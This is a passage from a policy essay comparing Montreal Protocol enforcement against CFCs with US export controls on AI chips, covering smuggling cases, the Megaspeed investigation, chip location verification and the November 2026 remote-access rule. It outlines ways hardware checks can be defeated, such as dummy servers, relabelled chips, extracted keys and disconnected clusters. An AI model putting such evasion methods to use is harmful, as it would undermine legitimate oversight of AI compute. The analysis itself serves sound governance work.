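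An Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of five regions, handles countries that miss a limit or fail to report. A government can refer itself to the committee. The usual result is a plan with yearly targets, which the full meeting of the parties adopts. The parties can also suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its trade rights. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours admitted they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties gave them more time and restricted Russian exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close the Russian factories around the end of 2000.

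### CFC smuggling and the licences of 1997

When the deadline arrived, millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and a federal tax had made the remaining supply expensive. Factories in Russia, China and India were still making CFC-12 cheaply. A commonly cited estimate of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s is about 20,000 tonnes a year. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the limits did not cover recycled material. Others declared that their cargo was only passing through the United States, then sold it there.

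The parties responded in 1997 with an amendment that requires each of them to license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. Customs officers can check a shipment against its licence, and the exporting government can ask the importing one whether it approved the purchase. This worked fairly well against false labels. But import and export licences cannot reveal a factory that secretly makes CFCs and sells them in the same country, as happened in the most serious known breach of the treaty.

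### The CFC-11 case

Parties had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010. The gas was still escaping from old insulating foam and refrigeration equipment, so scientists expected its emissions to decline slowly.

Scientists can estimate CFC-11 emissions without anyone's reports because they know roughly how fast sunlight destroys the gas. In the early 2010s, the atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of it. The gas lasts 52 years on average, so about 105,000 tonnes broke down each year. The total was falling by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so people must have been releasing about 55,000 tonnes a year.

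In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from an average of about 54,000. Changes in the winds that carry air down from the stratosphere could have caused part of the slowdown, which is one reason for the wide margin. Demolished buildings were an unlikely source, because the gas would have had to escape from their old foam much faster than before. The northern hemisphere's excess of CFC-11 over the southern had also grown, and at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air that carried extra CFC-11 also carried other pollutants typical of East Asia. The team concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

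Locating the source of the emissions required instruments closer to it. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which sample the air many times a day. They used wind models to work out where polluted air had come from. In 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from regions with no station near enough to detect it, including much of Africa, South Asia and South America.

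Neither study could identify a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, did so by contacting Chinese foam makers, and 18 of the 21 companies it reached in 2018 confirmed that they used CFC-11. They used it because it was cheap and made good foam. China's government then inspected foam makers across the country, closed illegal production sites and built laboratories to test foam. Inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the thousands of tonnes a year that scientists had measured, so nobody has fully explained where the gas came from.

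Emissions fell anyway, and by 2019 the world was emitting about 52,000 tonnes a year, roughly the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their earlier level. How much the illegal factories made is much less certain. Foam traps most of the gas at first, so the factories must have made more than had escaped, and the rest will leak out for decades.

The first published evidence appeared about six years after the extra emissions began. That is slow, but the scientists did not need China's permission for any of their work.

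### How exporters and BIS check on chips

The chip controls have no equivalent of Article 7. An American exporter must keep records and name the buyer, and usually the final user, but most buyers abroad have had no duty to tell BIS what happened to their chips. BIS therefore relies on exporters to prevent diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a user who was not allowed to buy it. An exporter breaks the law if it knows of a violation or is aware that one is highly probable. It is supposed to investigate warning signs, such as a customer founded shortly after the 2022 controls or a delivery address with no room for a data centre.

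The November 2026 rule adds to these checks by requiring exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to The Vanguard USA. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China must also identify their end users. This moves the American system a little closer to regular reporting, but the companies providing the information have an interest in keeping their customers.

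BIS also carries out end-use checks in person, either before it grants a licence or after delivery, when an officer compares the machines on site with the shipping records. It did about 1,500 checks in 2023, covering all types of controlled goods, not just chips. It has only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and in 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. A visit needs the host government's consent and shows only that the machines were there on that day.

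Inspections may not reveal that servers have been moved. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to send billions of dollars' worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, from which many allegedly went on to China. The prosecutors say the accused filled a warehouse with dummy servers for inspectors to count. If so, serial numbers gave little protection, because labels can be removed from servers and left in the warehouse.

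In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical methods for monitoring AI computing, Ansari (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after the sale and notice when it passes through a third country. The controls do not give officials either ability.

### How many chips reach China illegally

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Without a count of smuggled chips, its researchers extrapolated from evidence such as reported deals and resellers' offers, and had to judge how much of the trade nobody had seen. The top of the range is more than twenty times the bottom, which reflects how little is known about the trade.

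In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated from sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade that Chinese buyers had received at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the US government blocked the H20. A rack with eight B200s was selling in China for around $490,000, so $1 billion spent entirely on these racks would have bought about 16,000 chips. At that pace, a year's trade would come to about 65,000 B200s, equal to almost 150,000 H100s by TPP. This is close to the CNAS median, but the two estimates cover different periods, and the newspaper's is a minimum because it counts only the deals its reporters could find.

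Prosecutors have confirmed only part of this trade. The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that, under the Trump administration, it had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". In a Texas case, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty in 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that police more recently arrested a Californian man accused of smuggling over $300 million of Nvidia chips. Most of these cases are still allegations, and the number of arrests depends on how hard investigators look as well as on how much smuggling there is.

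Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors ask whether a buyer lied to a supplier about where servers would go. The country charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026, and some of the offences carry sentences of up to 20 years (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). The authorities also seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars in one case (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). In November they charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Even with the purchase records, investigators had not publicly established what was inside the servers.

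### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, partly to Chinese customers. Much of that renting was legal until November 2026. Investigators are trying to find out whether chips that should have stayed in Southeast Asia physically moved to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation but has not announced any charges against Megaspeed.

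Singapore's police began their own inquiry in February 2025. They found that companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, but they don't know whether the servers went further. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the company's declarations. But they found that she had knowingly played down her role at Megaspeed, so they gave her a warning and barred her from returning. The ministry complains that Super Micro gave its investigators limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to American officials since 2025 have produced little help.

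Journalists have reported much more than officials have confirmed. According to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips between June 2024 and February 2026. At around $40,000 each, that would be about 120,000 chips, nearly as many as CNAS's median estimate for all smuggling to China in 2024. The total smuggled to China could therefore depend heavily on whether Megaspeed's chips stayed where they were supposed to be. The Business Times' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* reports that Reuters found contracts worth $13.3 billion, but contracts are not proof of delivery.

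Tom's Hardware cites a New York Times report that Nvidia chips kept arriving at Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, for eight months after the "no sell" listing, directly or through other companies. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. An earlier investigation, in October 2025, claimed that about $2 billion of chips had gone on to China. Megaspeed denies any illegal trade and has hired an American law firm to review its processors. According to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, the company has said that inspections by American and Malaysian officials found nothing wrong, but the Malaysian trade ministry replied that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed.

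Megaspeed's accounts might have prompted closer checks much earlier. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal* cites company records showing that Megaspeed's assets rose from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion during 2024, and its liabilities rose almost as much. Many new AI cloud companies grew on borrowed money at the time, so this is not evidence of smuggling, but under the American guidance, exporters should question this sort of customer.

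Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 amid scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The officials have published no evidence, China's government calls the claim baseless, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November, saying it was satisfied with his candour, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026). President Trump said the government had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law. Nvidia's independent investigation continues, and Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that the company has created a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

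On the same day as the reinstatement, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the listing changes almost nothing, because BIS left out the designation that applies the foreign direct product rule to a listed company. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that the advanced computing version of that rule applies anyway, and that the listing adds a presumption of denial. Tom's Hardware has the stronger argument about Nvidia's best chips.

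Jensen Huang told members of Congress on 1 December that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". In remarks prepared for a Senate hearing two days later, he said he wanted to "get to the bottom of this", as The Straits Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang vows to 'get to the bottom' of chip diversion* reports. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. More than two years after the Commerce Department began looking, no official has said publicly where all of Megaspeed's chips are, despite sales records, a site visit and the involvement of three governments.

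### Checking a chip's location by radio and fibre

Location verification would let a supplier or government check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, then returns the signed number. The signature shows which chip answered, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies to a server within *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, and more like 26 in practice, because light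 travels about a third slower in optical fibre.

Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot fake a quick reply by putting an ordinary computer in Singapore, since that computer has no key and would have to forward the question to Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested or the chip may really be far away. The servers also have to be in the right places. Hanoi is within about 150 kilometres of the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China, unless measurements from other servers narrowed the area.

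Someone who managed to extract a chip's key could put it in a faster device near the server and pass every test. It is also easy to disconnect a cluster from the internet. A chip that does not respond might be in a smuggler's hands, broken, switched off or still in a box, and the check would not reveal its location in any of these cases. A successful check also does not show who is using the chip, because a Chinese company can rent one that stays in Malaysia.

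Nvidia announced software of this sort in December 2025. Customers can choose to install it to monitor their chips, and it can estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips, which have better security features than earlier generations. Smugglers have no reason to install optional software, so it will mainly confirm the locations of chips whose owners are willing to disclose them.

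The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. Within six months of becoming law, it would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The reporting duty may matter as much as the location requirement, because it would give BIS reports it does not get now. In mid-November 2026, ABC News still listed tracking AI chips among the proposals before the Senate. Chinese regulators reacted to the idea in July 2025 by summoning Nvidia over possible "back doors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

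Malaysia lets companies import AI chips without a permit, but since July 2025 they have needed one to send American high-performance chips out again. The trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could check one against the other. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment add perhaps a third, so 10,000 working H100s need around 17 megawatts. If a site that declared 10,000 chips drew only 2 megawatts, officials would have good reason to visit. But idle chips also use little power, and Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

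### Whether chips are easier to verify than CFCs

Advocates of governing AI through its hardware often say that computing power can be detected and quantified, and Ansari repeats both claims. Chips are clearly easier to count at the factory than CFCs. TSMC knows how many dies it has made and for whom, and each recent Nvidia data-centre chip has its own key, whereas cylinders of CFC-11 are hard to tell apart. A secret foundry for advanced chips would also be far harder to build than the small workshops that made CFC-11 in China.

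After sale the comparison mostly goes the other way:

| | CFC-11 | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each unit | None | Serial number and, in recent chips, a secret key |
| Evidence available without the violator's help | Gas in the air, anywhere in the world | Shipping records, informants, opened products, images of data centres |
| Uncertainty about the amount | 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000 | More than a twentyfold range for 2024 |
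| Place | A region, with part of the rise unlocated | Sometimes an exact address, sometimes nothing |

Scientists can detect CFC-11 leaking from a foam factory by sampling the air in another country, but a smuggled H100 leaves no such trace. Ansari mentions that infrared cameras can find undeclared data centres by their heat, but the heat does not show whether the chips inside came from Nvidia or Huawei, or whether they were imported legally. AI models are also weak evidence of smuggling. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad.

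Investigators have one advantage with chips, because every diverted one began as somebody's order. A supplier's records can lead to a named buyer, while the Jeju measurements led only as far as two provinces. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) expects suppliers to demand more documents about indirect sales now that the Commerce Department has shown it will ask for them. Mandatory reports by data centres, checked against factory records, would make this trail much harder to break.

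A country's response to what investigators find depends on whether it has accepted the limit. China had promised to give up CFC-11, so when scientists traced emissions of the gas to its eastern provinces, it had a treaty obligation to act and a reputation to protect. It has made no such promise about Nvidia's chips, which it thinks its companies should be free to buy. Malaysia and Singapore enforce only their own laws.

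## Rented computing, older chips and existing stocks

A limit can fall short even when everyone obeys it, because harm can come from stocks and uses it does not cover. The Montreal Protocol did not cover CFCs that people already owned. The chip controls do not cover older chips already in China, and for several years they also allowed Chinese companies, at least in practice, to rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

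### CFCs that the limits left out

When industrialised countries stopped making CFCs for most uses in 1996, millions of refrigerators, cars and buildings still contained them. Scientists call this stock a bank. The treaty calculates consumption from production and trade, so when a refrigerator leaks CFC-12 bought in 1985, the leak doesn't count against a country's limit. Banks empty slowly. If foam and equipment hold 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 and release 3.5 percent of the remainder each year, about 50,000 tonnes escape in the first year and about half the bank is left after 20 years.

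Megan Lickley of MIT and her colleagues estimated in 2020 that the remaining banks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. Governments could shorten the delay by collecting and destroying the gas, but the treaty does not require this, and extracting CFCs from the foam in demolished walls is expensive.

Technicians could also take CFCs out of one machine and put them in another. The parties do not count recycled material as consumption because recycling creates no new CFCs. Recycling let owners keep their equipment until it wore out.

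New production needed an exemption, which the parties granted for "essential" uses. These had to be necessary for health or safety or critical to society, with no acceptable substitute and too little stockpiled or recycled material to meet the need. Governments applied for a specific amount each year, and the treaty's technical panel reviewed the applications. Most of the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers until manufacturers switched to other propellants. The parties approved no new halon production for 1994, partly because existing stocks could supply the remaining uses.

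These gaps delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not defeat the limit, because a bank of existing chemicals can only shrink once production stops, and the exemptions for new production were capped each year.

### How Chinese companies rent chips abroad

A company with remote access rents computing power in somebody else's data centre, sending its programs and data there and getting the results back over the network. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports to third countries of advanced chips meant "for an entity" headquartered in China, but according to National Law Review, it did not expressly say that this included renting. TechSpot reports that the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated overseas leasing to Chinese customers as a violation,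 but the Trump administration dropped the rule.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. Chinese companies steadily moved more training offshore after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by Techzine. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) lists Alibaba and ByteDance among them. Both companies and Tencent have since reportedly used GB300s, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in Thailand, Malaysia and Japan (Asia Times' *US-China economic rivalry transforming into a battle for leverage*).

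Companies that rent computing may have to share capacity and wait for the operator to install new systems, according to Tom's Hardware. They can also lose access, which makes renting less of a problem for the United States than selling chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open in order to see what Chinese companies were doing, protect American cloud companies' market share and keep some leverage for later.

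Renting undermines controls meant to deny computing to particular users, but it would not get around a common limit on countries' chip totals. The Protocol counts a tonne of CFCs in the country that bought it, whoever uses it. A similar limit on chips would count an H100 in Malaysia towards Malaysia's total even if Alibaba rented it.

### How much computing China rents

The Institute for Progress, the American think tank whose estimates of Chinese computing appeared earlier, has published the most widely quoted figures. It adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing rented from foreign cloud companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article relaying the South China Morning Post, gives the totals in H100 equivalents:

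| | Rented abroad | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

These shares fit the figures Singh reports from the same think tank, a "quarter" by the end of 2026 and "one-third" by the end of 2027. The think tank made the 2027 forecast before the new rule. Its total of 4.6 million is far above the 1.7 million that *Chip-Exportkontrollen* attributes to it for the end of 2026, probably because the smaller figure leaves out some of the four sources.

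Rented computing is hard to measure because data centre operators rarely name their customers. If the true figure for 2026 were half a million H100 equivalents higher or lower, and the other sources stayed the same, the rented share would be anywhere from 12 to 29 percent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a loose upper limit by starting with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that are not cloud providers, and the computing reserved for leading American developers. That leaves about 9 million for rent, nine times what the institute thinks China uses.

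ChinaTalk's separate model puts the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, but the change came with a new model, so it is not evidence that Chinese companies were renting less. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes making such estimates either by counting the chips obtained by every route or by working backwards from the computing that China's AI models must need. A large gap between the two results would suggest that one method had left something out.

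Rented chips matter more for training than their share suggests, because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing China can use to train its most advanced models.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

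Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rents them to local banks. Alibaba asks to rent 800 of them. Their combined TPP is 12.7 million, just over the threshold of 12 million, so the Malaysian company needs a BIS licence before it agrees, although no server will move. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even if the company had no part in the original export. A supplier that knows about the arrangement also needs a licence to send the data centre more chips. The same rules apply to customers headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries.

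The rule keeps BIS's usual standard of knowledge but adds a presumption, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence unless the supplier first resolves the doubt. The Malaysian company must also look beyond its direct customers. For example, if a Singaporean software company rented the 800 chips to train a model for Alibaba, the transaction would still need a licence.

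Operators must add up the computing they provide across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two connected buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say it is unclear whether operators must also add together the computing they provide to separate customers. If three Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s at one site, each would have 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they would have 14.2 million.

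The exemption for commercial recommender systems requires suppliers to report the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks they carried out, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A system that can generate text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. Like an essential-use exemption under the Montreal Protocol, it protects a particular use, but it has no yearly limit and no panel to decide when that use is no longer necessary.

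The separate licence requirement for the five added countries, which include Malaysia and Singapore, applies to the chips regardless of who will use them. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls, and it can add more countries. American-owned recipients keep their exemption only if the supplier reports to BIS every month. They still need a licence to rent Chinese companies more than the threshold amount of computing, as WilmerHale finds no exception in the remote access rule for data centres run by American companies.

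Data centres inside the United States are the largest gap. ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese company renting in Virginia is not covered, though it expects BIS to clarify this. The Carnegie Endowment explains that BIS has little power here, because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign.

### The first weeks of enforcement

Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies must hold a licence by 17 February 2027; a pending application is not enough. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that BIS repeated the deadline in guidance on 1 December. BIS expects only about a hundred more applications a year and will judge them case by case.

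Until February, the best evidence is how companies have reacted. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity, so some operators or tenants probably stopped before they had to. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Lin relays a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model did not come out in November as expected and could be delayed into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could more than double if it lost all its overseas computing.

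The rule may not be the main reason for these delays. GLM-5.5 was due in the same month that the rule took effect, and training a large model usually takes more than a month. American companies were also stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that those efforts would affect updates to existing models sooner, while the loss of rented chips would mainly affect the long training runs for new flagship models.

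ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, partly because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang a week after the rule's release. Enforcement also depends on identifying who is renting the computing. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease computing in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule applies there too, but only if somebody in the chain knows, or should know, that the final customer is Chinese.

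### Objections from industry and host countries

The industry's lawyers question whether BIS has the power to do all this. Congress gave it authority over exports, and WilmerHale note that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend that authority to cloud computing. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS responds by regulating the chips and treating a new use of them as a transfer. That argument is stronger when applied to a company that owns the hardware than to one that only sells a service.

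BIS also says that some past rentals were already illegal because it had long required a licence for chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company. It now encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review describes the position as a retroactive ban dating from 2023, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". A data centre that relied on the old advice might have to choose between reporting something it thought was legal and hoping that BIS does not investigate.

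Other complaints are about how to comply. BIS has not defined the "significant volume" that triggers the February deadline, although it presumably means 12 million TPP. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has also not listed the factors it will consider or said what happens to an operator whose application is still pending. WilmerHale add that the threshold is less than half the amount that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship without a licence as a small order. Operators may also need to renegotiate contracts to learn who their customers' customers are.

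Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore's ministries were talking to affected companies and exploring ways to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean ones. She expects a two-tier market in which local operators need licences for their chips while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not, and says the rule could end the region's data centre boom. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on countries outside it, but they could escape that pressure by joining, whereas the chip rule exempts companies with American parents.

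### Older and weaker chips

The rule on renting does not affect chips that Chinese companies already own and keep in China. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. Other companies bought chips that Nvidia had slowed down for China, such as the H800 and H20, while they could. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, while smaller developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu have much smaller ones. It also reports that many H200s are said to be held in Hong Kong until Beijing allows them into the mainland.

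Companies can also pool weaker chips. It takes about 67,000 H20s to match the total processing performance (TPP) of 10,000 H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and an H20 up to 400, so the H20s need about 27 megawatts instead of 7. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $14 million a year before cooling. The chips add more to the cost, at about $800 million for the H20s (roughly $12,000 each) compared with $270 million for the H100s ($27,000 each). In *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, the American consultancy Creative Strategies expects China to accept higher power use and weaker chips in return for control over its supply.

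Pooling also puts more strain on the network. Eight H100s in one server exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second each, while the usual connection between servers carries about 50 gigabytes a second per chip. It takes almost seven H20 servers to do the work of one H100 server, so much of the data that would have stayed within one server has to travel over the slower connections between servers. Engineers can reduce the delay by rearranging the calculations, as DeepSeek did with its H800s, but this takes skill and time.

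More chips also mean more breakdowns. While Meta was training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected failures stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A cluster with 6.7 times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip would stop about every 28 minutes. If each failure stopped work for ten minutes, the share of time lost would rise from about 5 percent to more than a third.

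Running a trained model is easier to spread across weak chips than training is, because each server can answer different users and a failure in one does not stop the others. A company can therefore move its users onto H20s and save its best chips for training. The cost of pooling chips falls quickly as the chips get stronger. Before the US government allowed sales of the H200 to China, the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese developers could use it to build supercomputers that matched the best American ones at training models, at a cost about 50 percent higher.

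### Whether a stock of chips behaves like a bank of CFCs

A kilogram of CFC-11 does its damage once, after it escapes, so a bank of CFCs becomes less dangerous as it empties. A chip can keep working for years without being used up. Owners usually retire chips when newer ones do the same work for much less money, but a company that cannot buy newer chips has reason to keep its old ones until they break.

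How much an old stock matters therefore depends on whether we measure its share of world computing or the work it can do. If world AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, a stock that no one adds to will have about 3 percent of its original share after three years. By that measure it shrinks much faster than a CFC bank, which would still hold about 90 percent of its gas. But if the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, after three years the same chips will do work that would have taken about 23 times as many at the start. Even if a tenth of them failed each year, the remaining chips could do work that would have taken about 16 times the original stock.

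Old chips therefore do little to close China's gap after the first year or two, but a stock too small to train a dangerous model today might be large enough to train one in 2029. A limit on new chips that applied to every country would have the same weakness. It would also have to count or retire existing chips, which the Montreal Protocol never had to do with CFCs.

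## Substitutes, and the growth of Chinese chipmaking

As stockpiles of Nvidia chips age and renting gets harder, Chinese companies will depend more on chips made in China and on software that needs fewer chips. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because users found good substitutes for CFCs. Good substitutes for Nvidia's chips would instead weaken the chip controls by giving China the computing power that the United States wants to deny it.

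### What replaced CFCs

No single chemical replaced CFCs. Some users switched quickly because an ordinary chemical or a different method worked just as well. Aerosol makers turned to propane and butane, which are flammable but cheaper than CFCs, or sold pump sprays and roll-on sticks. Electronics companies had used CFC-113 to wash solder residue off circuit boards, and several found that with a different solder paste they no longer needed to wash the boards. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, had stopped using CFC-113 by early 1992. The company reported spending about $1 million on the change and saving about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal.

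Substitutes were harder to find for refrigerators and air conditioners, which need a fluid that boils at the right temperature and is safe if it leaks. Chemical companies offered two families of gases. One was HCFCs, which are like CFCs but contain hydrogen, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22 was already common in home air conditioners, so it was available immediately. The parties treated HCFCs as a temporary measure and agreed in 1992 to phase them out too.

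HFCs contain no chlorine, so their ozone depletion potential is zero. Between about 1992 and 1994, carmakers moved the air conditioners in new cars from CFC-12 to HFC-134a. The new gas does not mix with the old compressor oil, so engineers had to change the oil and some seals and hoses. It cost several times as much, but a car needs only about a kilogram, so even a price difference of $10 a kilogram added about $10 to the cost of a car. Converting an old car cost much more, which helps explain why smugglers kept finding buyers for CFC-12.

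By common estimates, HCFCs and HFCs together replaced only about a fifth of CFC use. Users replaced the rest with other chemicals and methods, or eliminated it by wasting less.

### The Kigali Amendment

HCFCs and HFCs still warm the climate. Scientists compare gases by global warming potential, the warming a kilogram causes over 100 years relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024) gives a figure of up to 2,000 for HCFCs. The treaty uses 10,900 for CFC-12 and 1,430 for HFC-134a, so replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a cut the warming per kilogram by 87 percent. But the treaty put no limit on HFCs, and demand for air conditioning was growing fast.

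The parties added HFCs to the protocol at Kigali in 2016. The amendment measures them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and requires most rich countries to cut consumption by 85 percent by 2036 and China, the largest producer, by 80 percent by 2045. Scientists expect the cuts to avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100. Chemical companies again had a replacement to sell. Honeywell and DuPont had developed HFO-1234yf for car air conditioners. It lasts only days in the air and causes almost no warming, but it breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which builds up in water. Scientists disagree about how much that matters.

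Substitutes can therefore cause harm that nobody was counting when they were introduced. The parties could deal with this because they had permanent expert panels and could add chemicals to the treaty's list. Rooper reports that the amount of HCFCs in the atmosphere has started to fall, by about three-quarters of a percentage point so far.

### Why a substitute for an Nvidia chip is different

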